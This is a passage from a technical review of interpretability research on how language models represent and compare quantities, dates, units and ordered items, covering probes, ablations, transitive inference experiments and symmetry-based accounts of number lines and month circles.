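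In this circuit, attention heads in the middle layers copy the 32 to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in the last four layers then raise the scores of later years. Each neuron in these MLPs raises or lowers the scores of a fixed set of end years by an amount that depends on the start year. No single neuron favors later years for every start year, but many neurons together produce a cutoff near 32.

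The hidden states were arranged in order of start year, as we would expect if the model treated years as places on a path. But removing the directions that showed this order had little effect. When the team removed all the information about the year that a linear function could read from the attention heads' output, the model's advantage for valid years fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. The circuit could be a lookup table, in which the start year 32 activates a memorised set of later years.

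GPT-2 also used the circuit when it shouldn't have. Given a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still favoured years after 32. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeated 32 instead of using the circuit. A model comparing positions would have to reverse direction for an earlier year, and GPT-2 evidently didn't. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare. GPT-2 is a very old and small model, so newer ones may work differently.

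### Who was born first?

A question about which of two people was born first usually doesn't include their birth years, so a model can't compare the digits directly. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B to compare birth years, death years and the latitudes of places. One question, for example, was whether the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi.

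They used partial least squares, as Heinzerling and Inui had done for single facts, to predict each number from the hidden state at the name. Five directions predicted all three properties with an *R*² above .8. They then pushed the state for the second name along the main direction and counted how often the answer changed. For birth and death years, it changed more often than when they pushed in a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, the difference was small. Results for birth years were similar in Mistral and Qwen models.

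El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves both numbers and then uses their positions to answer. Their measure doesn't quite establish this, because it counts any change of answer as a success. Shifting Messi's birth year later could change the answer to "Was Ronaldo born before Messi?" from no to yes, but should never change it from yes to no. An intervention that merely disrupted the model's processing might cause both changes. The experiment therefore shows that these directions affect comparisons, but not that the model subtracts one position from the other.

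### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

Digits are also less useful when two numbers are in different notations. To compare 5.7 × 10² with 580, a model could convert one of them and then compare digits, or it could locate both on the same magnitude axis. Yuchi and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on such pairs, after finding that the models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

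A probe trained on both notations could read the numbers from Mistral-7B with a typical error of 2.3%. But across the models, comparing the two readings was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. The team therefore trained a second probe to read the answer directly from the hidden state at the end of the question, and it was right at least 93% of the time in every model.

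The models themselves did much worse. Given one example of the task, they named the larger number 50% to 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The team then fine-tuned each model on the task, with and without a penalty for the second probe's errors. This penalty, called the probe's loss, trains the model to form hidden states from which the probe can predict the right answer.

| Model | Probe | Answer in words | After fine-tuning | With the probe's loss added |
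|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

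The gap between the first two columns could appear even if the models had not worked out which number was larger. Subtraction is a linear operation, so if the last hidden state holds both magnitudes, a linear probe can compute the difference. But Yuchi and colleagues found that in four models, the second probe did much better on close numbers than a probe that estimated the ratio between them, which is some evidence that these models had already made the comparison.

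The comparison between the probe and the model was also uneven, because the probe learned from 8,000 questions and the model saw one example. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number. When the team swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama 2 consistently chose the first, so it was copying the position of the example's answer rather than comparing values. More examples helped every model, but even with five, the small models' accuracy was close to chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%. On such pairs, the larger GPT-4.1 was right about 75% to 85% of the time.

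Fine-tuning with the probe's loss added gave an average accuracy of 94.8%, compared with 91.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. That may be true, but the added loss is also a second way of training the model on which number is larger. Training the model to represent the magnitudes themselves more accurately didn't help, possibly because the representations were already accurate enough. The gain is therefore not evidence that the model compares positions on a line.

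### Comparing 900 grams with 2 kilograms

When two quantities have different units, the larger number can belong to the smaller quantity, as with 900 grams and 2 kilograms. A model could convert both to grams and compare 900 with 2,000, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately and then combine the results.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) describes the second method with logarithms to base 10. For 900 grams and 2 kilograms, the number gap is log(900/2), or 2.65. The unit gap is log(1/1000), or −3, because a gram is a thousandth of a kilogram. Their sum is −0.35, which is negative, so 2 kilograms is heavier. Converting 2 kilograms to 2000 grams first gives the same result, since log 900 − log 2000 is also −0.35.

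The two methods therefore give the same answer if the model calculates exactly, but they can differ if it approximates the gaps. The table shows what happens when the first quantity changes.

| Comparison | Number gap | Unit gap | Sum | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg and 2 g | 0.18 | 3 | 3.18 | 3 kg |
| 5 g and 2 kg | 0.40 | −3 | −2.60 | 2 kg |
| 900 g and 2 kg | 2.65 | −3 | −0.35 | 2 kg |
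| 2,100 g and 2 kg | 3.02 | −3 | 0.02 | 2,100 g |

A model that used only the signs of the gaps would get the first comparison right, because both signs favour 3 kilograms. It would treat the other three alike, because each has the larger number on the left and the larger unit on the right. If it gave more weight to the unit, it would choose 2 kilograms in all three and be wrong about 2,100 grams. If it gave more weight to the number, it would be wrong about 5 grams and 900 grams. Knowing roughly how large the number gap is, such as whether it exceeds a factor of a thousand, would prevent some of these errors.

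Sasaki and colleagues tested how well Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters compare lengths and masses. The models were accurate when one quantity was much larger than the other, and made most of their errors when the difference between the numbers nearly cancelled the difference between the units. Comparisons between metric and imperial units were generally harder than comparisons within one system.

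Either rules of thumb or a noisy common scale could produce errors on close quantities. To separate the two explanations, the team tried to predict how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other. The table gives the *R*² of these predictions for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on lengths in metric units. A question counts as close if the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

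| Information used for the prediction | All questions | Close questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gap between the quantities | .69 | .02 |
| Each quantity's position on a common scale | .69 | .04 |
| Exact number gap and unit gap | .71 | .06 |
| Only the signs of the number gap and unit gap | .82 | .76 |

The first three rows are similar because all three predictions are linear functions of nearly the same information. So splitting the quantity into a number and a unit doesn't improve the prediction much, and the improvement comes from using only the signs.

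Some of that improvement may come from questions where both lengths have the same unit, which the team's setup allows. For 4.5 cm and 4.6 cm, the sign of the difference between the numbers shows which length is larger. The signs would therefore predict the behaviour of a model that is reliable when the units match and less certain when they differ. Such a model wouldn't fit a common scale very well, because 4.6 cm and 46 mm are the same point on that scale, and comparing either with 4.5 cm should be equally difficult.

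The team also looked for the two gaps in the model's hidden states. They trained one subspace for the number gap and another for the unit gap, then replaced the contents of each with those from a different question. For example, a number gap of 2.65 from "900 g or 2 kg" and a unit gap of 3 from "5 kg or 7 g" add up to 5.65, so the model should choose the first quantity. When the team made these replacements at the end of the second quantity, the model gave the predicted answer in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50% expected by chance.

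Replacing the two quantities' positions on a common scale, or replacing both numbers and both units separately, also worked better than chance but less well. This ranking held in every model the team tested and is the best evidence that models compare numbers with numbers and units with units.

This test is weaker evidence that the comparison is rough, because the predicted answers came from the exact gaps, so a model that added those gaps precisely would also pass. The subspaces were also large, with 1,024 directions in the main experiment, although the ranking was the same with 256. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

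### Having both magnitudes and still answering wrongly

Models don't seem to use a single common scale for all comparisons. Digits explain the results for ordinary numerals better than a common scale does, and so do separate gaps in number and unit for measurements. Birth-year comparisons are the most likely to use a common scale, though the evidence doesn't show that the model subtracts positions. In Cacioli's harder comparisons, moving a quantity along the magnitude axis had only a small effect.

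This helps explain how a model can represent both magnitudes and still choose the wrong number as larger. A common scale helps only if later layers read both numbers from it in the same way. A layer that had learned to read only ordinary numerals could fail on scientific notation, as probes trained that way did. It might read 580 correctly but misread 5.7 × 10² as 600 and so produce the wrong answer, even though a probe trained on both notations could read both numbers correctly.

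Information about the numbers' magnitudes may also appear too late for the model to use it well. In the cross-notation experiment, magnitudes became easy to read only after several layers, and the answer to the comparison became readable later still. Models whose first three layers allowed more accurate readings of magnitude also answered more accurately. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that magnitude information is more useful when it appears early because more layers remain to use it. But with only seven models, the correlation could just mean that better models both represent magnitude better in early layers and compare numbers more accurately.

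A model that compares two numbers correctly still has to turn the result into an answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues tested a model only on people whose birth years it could state correctly. It got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong with the best wording they tried, and half wrong with the worst. The stored years were the same for both wordings, so the difference in accuracy must come from how the model used them.

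Writing out intermediate steps can avoid some of these problems. In one example that Sasaki and colleagues examined, a version of Qwen3 trained to reason in text before answering compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm. It converted the first length to 45.97 mm, so that it only had to compare two ordinary numerals, and correctly chose the second length.

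## Working out an order from separate facts

In the comparisons so far, the model was either given each quantity in the question or had already learned it. People can also work out an order from facts that give no quantities. If Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, then Leo is taller than Zoe, although no single fact mentions both. Psychologists call this transitive inference. Monkeys, rats and pigeons can do it too, after learning only which item ranks higher in each pair of neighbouring items.

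### Comparing ranks or following the chain

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to solve such problems. A learner using the geometric strategy turns the facts into ranks, such as 4 for Leo, 3 for Max, 2 for Owen and 1 for Zoe. It can then answer any question about their order by comparing two ranks. A learner using the algebraic strategy goes through the facts one at a time, without storing ranks. It starts from Leo, then moves to Max, Owen and Zoe in turn. If it reaches the end of the chain without finding the other person, it can conclude that they are in the opposite direction.

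The strategies predict opposite effects of distance, the number of links between two items. A learner that stores slightly noisy ranks may confuse neighbours but will rarely confuse the two ends. If the learner instead follows the chain, it takes longer and has more chances to go wrong as the distance grows.

Russin and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of nine items. They assume that a learner comparing ranks misjudges the difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, so its accuracy at distance *d* is Φ(*d*/3), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A learner following the chain starts in a random direction, has time for one to five steps, and guesses if it hasn't finished. These assumptions give the following accuracies.

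| Links between the items | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing ranks | 63% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Following the chain | 100% | 85% | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |

The first row rises, like people's accuracy with digits, and the second falls. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the directions don't.

A learner could also work out ranks from facts it has just read. Russin and colleagues expect this to be rare, because ranking everyone requires reading every fact, while following the chain requires only some of them. Their argument assumes one question per list, and a learner that expected twenty questions about Leo and his friends would do better to rank them first.

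### Learning a line from neighbouring pairs

In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) tested whether a network would form ranks without being instructed to. Singh used very small transformers, the type of network that language models use, with one layer and about 50,000 parameters. Each had to learn a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items but was trained only on pairs of neighbouring items. With 15 items, there are 28 such pairs (counting both ways round), which leaves 182 for testing.

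The networks learned the training pairs almost at once. They learned to judge distant pairs later, as the items' vectors moved into a line. With 15 items, position along the first principal component correlated with rank at .96. With further training, the vectors fit a line less well and accuracy on distant pairs fell. Singh reports results from the moment when that accuracy was highest, so they show the networks' best performance rather than the outcome of continued training.

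Singh explains the line with a minimum-norm argument. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights, so it should favour the arrangement with the shortest vectors among those that fit the training pairs.

1. Suppose the network gives each item a score, which is its position along one direction, and ranks the item with the higher score above the other. To get the training pairs right, each item must score at least some margin γ above the one below it.
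2. Any part of an item's vector at right angles to that direction makes the vector longer without changing the score. The shortest vectors have no such part, so the items all lie on one line.
3. A gap wider than γ also wastes length, because the items on either side could move closer together. Every gap is therefore exactly γ.
4. The total squared length is smallest when the line is centred on zero.

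With four people and a margin of 1, the scores are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares add up to 5. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would fit the facts equally well, but their squares add up to 14. Leo scores 3 more than Zoe, although no training pair included them both. The distance effect follows directly from this gap, which is three times the difference between neighbours.

A network can make transitive inferences mainly because it gives each item a single score and compares the scores. Any scores that put neighbouring items in the right order also put all the items in order, even if they are unevenly spaced, such as 0, 1, 10 and 11. Weight decay therefore explains only why the line is evenly spaced. It may matter more in practice, since Singh reports that networks trained without it never formed a line.

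The items at the ends were further from their neighbours than the argument predicts. Singh says this is because they have only one neighbour each, but the proof covers that case and still gives equal gaps. A better explanation is that the networks' actual training objective keeps rewarding wider gaps beyond any fixed margin. Widening an end gap moves only one item, while widening a middle gap pushes half the items outward, so the end gaps can grow with less overall movement. People also do better on pairs that include the first or last item.

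Even when the networks made no errors, the difference between their scores for the right and wrong answers rose steadily with the distance between the two items in the order, as did the items' separation along the line.

Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using the digits 0 to 9, the months, and adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The results were weaker. The digits' positions had a correlation of about .81 with their rank, but only along the second principal component, because 0 was far from the other digits on the first. The months reached .41, which is unsurprising if they lie on a circle. Singh calls the digits the most clearly ordered set in one passage and the adjectives in another. With so few items and several components to choose from, a moderate correlation is easy to find by chance. Singh didn't change any of these positions, so the results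 don't show whether Qwen uses them.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Singh's networks learned one order through repeated training, which stored it in their weights. A language model would normally get the facts about Leo and Zoe in its prompt, and it may handle those differently. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases in small transformers, using orderings of seven images of handwritten characters.

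When the order was the same throughout training, the networks behaved like Singh's. They were trained only on neighbouring pairs but did better than chance on distant ones, and were most accurate when the images were furthest apart in the order.

In the other condition, the order changed with every example. The prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs, and the network had to answer a question about one of them. It learned to do this perfectly, but it performed at chance on distant pairs unless the pair included the first or last image. Attention heads had learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label, which doesn't work for a distant pair like Leo and Zoe because the prompt has no label for it. The end images were easier because each appeared with only one neighbour, and the network could learn that the top one always ranks higher.

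The same kind of network could make transitive inferences from the prompt when training included distant pairs, but its accuracy didn't rise with distance. Geerts and colleagues also trained networks on linear regression, where each prompt gives examples of inputs and outputs from a new linear function and the network has to predict the next output. When given the ordering problems without further training, these networks judged distant pairs correctly, and their accuracy rose with distance.

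Regression helps because a linear function compares two items by subtraction. If it has to return 1 for Leo and Max and 1 for Max and Owen, the simplest solution is to give each person a score and subtract one score from the other, which gives 2 for Leo and Owen. These networks apparently formed ranks from facts in the prompt, so the source of the facts doesn't by itself determine the strategy.

Geerts and colleagues also asked large language models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle before answering yes or no. Accuracy was higher with the number line in every model except the smallest, especially when the order conflicted with real-world knowledge. This doesn't show that the models placed the items on a line, because putting sizes on a circle is an odd instruction that could have confused the models and lowered their accuracy.

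### Familiar and new orders

Russin and colleagues compared both strategies in the same people. They told 40 adults that aliens preferred some everyday objects to others. In 100 training trials, participants learned a fixed order of seven objects from questions about neighbouring pairs, usually with clues on the screen. They then answered questions about those objects with the clues hidden and about new objects with all the necessary clues shown in a scrambled order.

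The table gives a typical participant's accuracy, calculated from the team's fitted statistical models, along with the response times.

| | Familiar objects, clues hidden | New objects, clues shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on neighbours | 74% | 94% |
| Accuracy six links apart | 92% | 70% |
| Response time | About 2 to 3 seconds at any distance | From about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 for the longest distance |

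The averages fit the two strategies well, but individuals varied. Only 22 of the 40 participants showed both accuracy trends, though 39 took longer over distant pairs of new objects. The instructions also used a worked example to teach participants to combine clues, which may be why they followed the chain. People compare digits faster when the digits are further apart, but they were no faster on distant pairs of familiar objects.

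The training trials suggest that people first answered by linking the clues and later began to remember the order. The team put extra objects between the two objects in the question, which lengthened the chain of clues. Longer chains led to more errors in the first half of training but made little difference to accuracy in the second half.

Russin and colleagues trained small transformers to write out a chain of facts before answering, then taught them one fixed order. The networks showed the same two accuracy trends. But the team had built the chain into the training, and the number of steps depended on how the networks wrote it. Three versions needed more steps for distant pairs than for close ones. A fourth, in which the networks wrote the relation inferred so far instead of copying facts, needed slightly fewer.

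The team tested 22 large language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none trained specifically for this task. For familiar orders, such as countries by population and animals by weight, the prompt gave no facts. For new orders, it gave ten facts in scrambled order, such as "Bob > Mike", about people's heights or the populations of invented cities. Eighteen models did better than chance on the familiar orders. When the items being compared were farther apart in the order, 15 of those 18 did better on familiar orders but worse on new ones.

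The trend for familiar orders is the less surprising result, because Russin and colleagues chose the items so that neighbours would be hard to tell apart and distant pairs easy. In three of the five sets, each item was about 1.6 times the size of the one before it. A model with only a rough estimate of each country's population would show the same trend without storing any ranks.

The falling accuracy on new orders is more informative because the names don't indicate height. But the models answered immediately, without writing out a chain. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model's fixed number of layers limits how many links it can follow before answering. The falling accuracy is consistent with a model following a few links internally, but also with one that matches neighbouring pairs to the stated facts and mostly guesses about the rest.

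When the models could reason in writing, their accuracy on new orders improved. In 18 of 19 models, reaching 90% of the model's best accuracy took more tokens for new orders than for familiar ones, and the number of tokens grew with the distance between the two items. A model that sorted the whole list before answering should need about the same amount of text for every pair, so the growth suggests that the models followed the chain instead.

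### When the facts contradict what a model knows

If the prompt states that trucks are larger than windmills, a learner that compares stored sizes will answer differently from one that follows the stated facts. Russin and colleagues relied on such conflicts to find out which strategy a learner was using.

In a second experiment, 99 people read eight scrambled statements about the weights of nine animals and answered according to the statements. Accuracy rose with distance when the statements were true and fell with distance when they followed a shuffled order. More people dropped out or answered at chance in the shuffled condition, but the difference between conditions remained when the analysis included those at chance.

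The small transformers usually gave the familiar answer when they had to respond immediately, even if the prompt reversed the order. With more reasoning steps, they followed the prompt more often, though pairs farther apart in the order took more steps to correct. The team then tested language models on the five kinds of real-world order. In 81 of the 110 combinations of model and order, accuracy was higher with true facts than with reversed ones, even though the models were instructed to ignore outside knowledge. In 98 of the 110, accuracy on reversed facts increased as the models wrote more.

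### Removing one strategy at a time

Russin and colleagues also tried to disable each strategy separately. To disable the geometric one, they found the direction that encoded an item's rank and erased the item's position along it in every layer, wherever the item appeared. To disable the algebraic one, they switched off the attention heads that attended most to the relevant facts while the model wrote out its reasoning.

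| What they removed | Familiar order, immediate answer | Facts in the prompt, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank direction | Much less accurate | Largely unaffected |
| Heads that read the facts | Largely unaffected | Much less accurate |

This happened in both the small transformers and Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Erasing a random direction or switching off random heads served as a control.

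In the small transformers, the team could also change the ranks instead of erasing them. Reversing the positions along the rank direction pushed accuracy below chance and reversed the distance effect. Replacing the ranks with an unrelated order made the networks' immediate answers follow that order. This is clear evidence that the networks use the ranks, and it is stronger than any evidence so far that models compare written numbers by their positions. Editing every layer and every mention of an item may have helped, because it left fewer intact copies of the rank for the network to use.

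The evidence about the heads is less clear. In Qwen, the team switched off 32 of 4,096 heads, because switching off 16 impaired reasoning for only one of the three orders they tried. They used only one random set of heads as a control. In another group of small transformers, removing two random heads impaired reasoning about as much as removing the two that read the facts, so the reasoning in those networks was distributed across more heads.

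The two strategies also suit different kinds of training. Storing an order takes effort up front but saves the network from following a chain for every question. In one of the team's illustrations, learning an order takes as much effort as 160 steps along a chain. If questions average 3.5 links and comparing two ranks counts as one step, storing the order takes less total effort after 64 questions. Small transformers that mostly saw the same few orders learned to recall them, while those that saw many conflicting orders learned to reason from the prompt. Networks trained between these extremes did both.

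### Giving a language model a line

An engineer can also build the line outside the model. Olivier and Bouraoui (2025), in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Reasoning System Grounded in Schematic Representations*, did this with Embodied-LM, a system based on the same theory of bodily schemas that Lakoff and Núñez use. GPT-4 translates a problem into a short program that places each item as a point on a line and turns each fact into a constraint, such as "the limousine is left of the truck". A separate logic solver then finds the layouts that satisfy all the constraints and accepts an answer only if it holds in every one.

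One problem concerns five vehicles at an antique car show. The station wagon is the oldest, the sedan is newer than the motorcycle, the limousine is newer than the sedan, and the truck is newer than the limousine. The only order that fits, from oldest to newest, is station wagon, motorcycle, sedan, limousine, truck. Once the vehicles are placed on a line in this order, their positions show that the motorcycle is older than the truck, without a separate deduction.

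Embodied-LM got 91% right on LogicalDeduction, a set of multiple-choice problems of this kind. Olivier and Bouraoui compare this with scores from another paper, in which GPT-4 alone got 71%, or 75% when it reasoned in writing. They also solved one puzzle about three houses and their owners using containers instead of a line.

The gain probably comes more from the solver than from placing items on a line. Two other systems that translate problems into formal logic for a solver, without a spatial layout, scored 88% and 89%, and a third system, SymbCoT, scored 93%. In the solver, "left of" only means that one coordinate is smaller than another. Embodied-LM also discards a problem after three failed attempts to write a working program, which would inflate its score if those problems didn't count as errors.

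We can learn more about spatial layouts from the system's mistakes. GPT-4 sometimes put the newest vehicle at the left end and then wrote later constraints as though newer meant further right. Age has no left or right, so GPT-4 had to assign it a direction and use that direction throughout. But the instructions included examples of items on a timeline, so the results don't show that GPT-4 would use one without being prompted.

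### Holding a place or travelling link by link

The meaning of "using a path" depends on the strategy. Under the geometric strategy, it means giving each person a position. Leo has a position whether or not anyone asks about Zoe, and the learner can compare the two without moving from one to the other. A learner can therefore pass the tests of order and use without passing the test of motion.

A learner using the algebraic strategy moves along a chain of separate facts. Max has no position of his own, only links to Leo and Owen, and the learner reaches Zoe by passing through everyone in between. This matches Lakoff and Núñez's schema for motion, and it is more like moving along a path than anything GPT-J does when it adds 36 and 59. But when a language model follows the chain in writing, the intermediate steps are sentences in its output. The four tests check for positions in hidden states,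 so they could miss these steps entirely.

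## Where the lines and circles come from, and whether space plays a part

GPT-J formed a number line and Llama a circle of months while learning to predict text, without anyone building these structures in, so something about text must produce them. It could be that people write about numbers as if they moved, saying that they climb, fall and approach one another. Or it could be something simpler, such as how often two words appear near each other.

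### Why twelve months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue for the simpler explanation. They start with word embeddings, an older kind of language model that learns one vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two is close to the score

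*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ),

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear close together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the probabilities of each word on its own. The score is zero if the two words meet as often as chance predicts, and positive if they meet more often.

The main assumption is that the score for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and February score the same as November and December. This is roughly true in Wikipedia. The circle follows from this assumption in three steps.

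1. Let *C*(*d*) be the score for two months that are *d* months apart. In the twelve-by-twelve table of scores, each row is the row above moved along by one place.
2. The principal components of the months' vectors are lists of twelve values that this table rescales without changing their shape. A wave that fits *k* times into the year is such a list. Multiplying the table by the wave gives, for month *m*, Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*k*(*m* + *d*)/12) = λₖ cos(2π*k*m/12), where λₖ = Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12) and both sums run over all twelve intervals. The terms that would distort the wave cancel, because *d* months earlier has the same score as *d* months later.
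3. The sine wave that fits *k* times has the same λₖ. A month's coordinates on these two components are therefore a cosine and a sine of equal size, which puts the months on a circle with a radius proportional to √λₖ.

If the score falls steadily as two months get further apart, the wave that fits once into the year is the strongest. Suppose the scores, in arbitrary units, fall by one per month, from 6 for a month paired with itself to 0 for months half a year apart. The circle produced by this wave then accounts for 83% of the variation among the months. In real text, a weaker wave that fits twice into the year bends the circle into a saddle.

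The same assumption matters for the motion test. If scores depend only on the interval between months, so do the distances between their vectors, and a single rigid movement of the whole arrangement takes each month's vector to the next. A regular step from month to month can therefore come from word counts alone, even in a model that never uses the step.

Years don't wrap round, so their waves don't have to fit a whole number of times into the range. Karkada and colleagues assume that the score for a pair of years falls exponentially with the gap between them. The slowest wave then broadly rises from the early years to the late ones, and the next slowest is high in the middle and low towards both ends. Plotting these two waves against each other gives an open curve. Faster waves add ripples like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count.

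These shapes matched the embeddings the team trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Some of the mismatches make sense. In the embeddings, "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, and the years of the two world wars put kinks in the curve. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar hidden states because the model reads numbers one digit at a time.

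The waves also explain why a linear probe can read the year from a curve, since a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If each wave completes a whole number of cycles over the range, the slowest wave captures 61% of the line's variance, the slowest three capture 83% and the slowest ten capture 94%.

### Taking away the links between months

Karkada and colleagues then tried to disrupt the circle by setting every score between two months in their table to zero, the level expected by chance. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but in the experiment they edited the scores directly. From the edited table, they built new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months, leaving out "May", still lay in the right order around a circle.

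The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often with "August", so the time of year affects scores throughout the vocabulary. The team had changed only 144 of 625 million entries. The circle still appeared when they kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but the months came out in no clear order when they replaced the seasonal words with "one" to "seventeen". An embedding could therefore learn the circular order of the months from words like "ski" and "hurricane", without any text that lists the months or describes the year as a cycle.

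The theory is harder to apply to numbers. Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as another example of an open sequence, but they tested years. The pair 3 and 5 may not have the same score as the pair 93 and 95. If the score depended on the ratio between two numbers instead of the difference, the same argument would apply along a logarithmic scale and give the compressed spacing that Cacioli found. That would be a neater explanation than one based on how often single numbers appear, but it depends on what the scores for numbers are. The theory also can't apply directly to Haiku's character count, because no word in the text stands for being 42 characters into a line.

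The argument extends beyond lines and circles. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) proves that whenever the scores stay the same under some group of rearrangements, that group determines the form of the coordinates. One of its examples is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving every chord up by the same interval, or turning every chord upside down, leaves the pattern of scores largely unchanged. A perfectly symmetric version of the table accounted for 82% of the variation in the real one. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, and the embeddings closely matched this prediction.

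### Waves without digits

Some of the periodic structure in numbers appears even in statistics simpler than those of word pairs. Fu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for spikes, meaning waves much stronger than those of nearby periods. They found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from ordinary text, including GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3, networks with quite different designs, and word embeddings. They found the same spikes without any model, in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 appears. Presumably people write 20, 50 and 300 more often than 23, 51 and 307, so the counts go up and down every ten numbers.

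Strength at period 10, or at the faster waves that fit evenly into it, means that the average position of numbers ending in 7 differs from the average for numbers ending in 8. To separate the two groups, a system also has to keep the numbers within each group close together, so a spike at period 10 doesn't show that it separates numbers by their last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that separation with a linear probe requires some strength at these periods, but that no amount of strength guarantees it.

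One example puts each number on a line at 5 times its last digit plus *B* times the number formed by its other digits, which places 37 at 35 + 3*B*.

| Number | Position if *B* = 0.03 | Position if *B* = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 35.09 | 128 |
| 47 | 35.12 | 159 |
| 38 | 40.09 | 133 |
| 41 | 5.12 | 129 |

With *B* at 0.03, all the numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 have positions between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 have positions between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can separate the two groups. With *B* at 31, the number 41 is placed between the numbers 37 and 38, and a linear probe does hardly better than guessing. Yet in both cases the average positions of groups with neighbouring last digits are 5 apart, so the period-10 waves are equally strong.

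This also happens in practice. Fu and colleagues trained several networks, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. A linear probe read the last digit from a transformer's embeddings with about 87% accuracy. For an LSTM, an older design that passes a running memory from word to word, accuracy was about 10%, the level expected from guessing. The LSTM had stronger period-10 waves, but its embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that they overlapped with those for other digits. Adding shortcuts that carry each layer's input past the layer raised the probe's accuracy on the LSTM to about 45%.

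The team trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text to find out which features matter. They reported scores corrected for guessing. The table shows these scores converted into the share of last digits that the probe got right.

| Training text | Last digits read correctly |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 79% |
| At most two numbers visible together | 58% |
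| Only one number visible at a time | 51% |
| Only 64 tokens visible at a time | 75% |
| Only two tokens visible at a time | 47% |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 36% |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 10% |

Unlike the digits, the spikes survived every change, even the last one, which leaves only the frequencies. A transformer learns the digits partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. Word pairs account for only some of this learning, since the probe reached about 36% on word embeddings trained on the same text, less than on the transformer trained on one number at a time. When the team then trained the models on long additions, the one first trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one first trained on random numbers.

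These results weaken one piece of evidence that different models share a code for numbers. Štefánik and colleagues found the same strongest frequencies in eight models, but if token counts alone can produce the spikes, some of that agreement may arise because round numbers appear more often in text. Their probes are better evidence because they recover exact values.

The periods depend on how people write numbers. On ordinary text, the probes performed near chance at identifying remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on addition written in base 15, the networks instead separated numbers by their remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. If the periods came from a general sense of quantity or space, we would not expect them to change with the base.

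### Maps learned from text

Language models can learn spatial information from text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose work Karkada and colleagues set out to explain, found that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from a model's hidden states.

Karkada and colleagues explain the map in the same way as the months. They assumed that the score for two American states depends only on the distance between their centres, which predicts waves that vary slowly across the country. They found similar waves in word embeddings and in Gemma, but in Gemma only after setting aside the strongest component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

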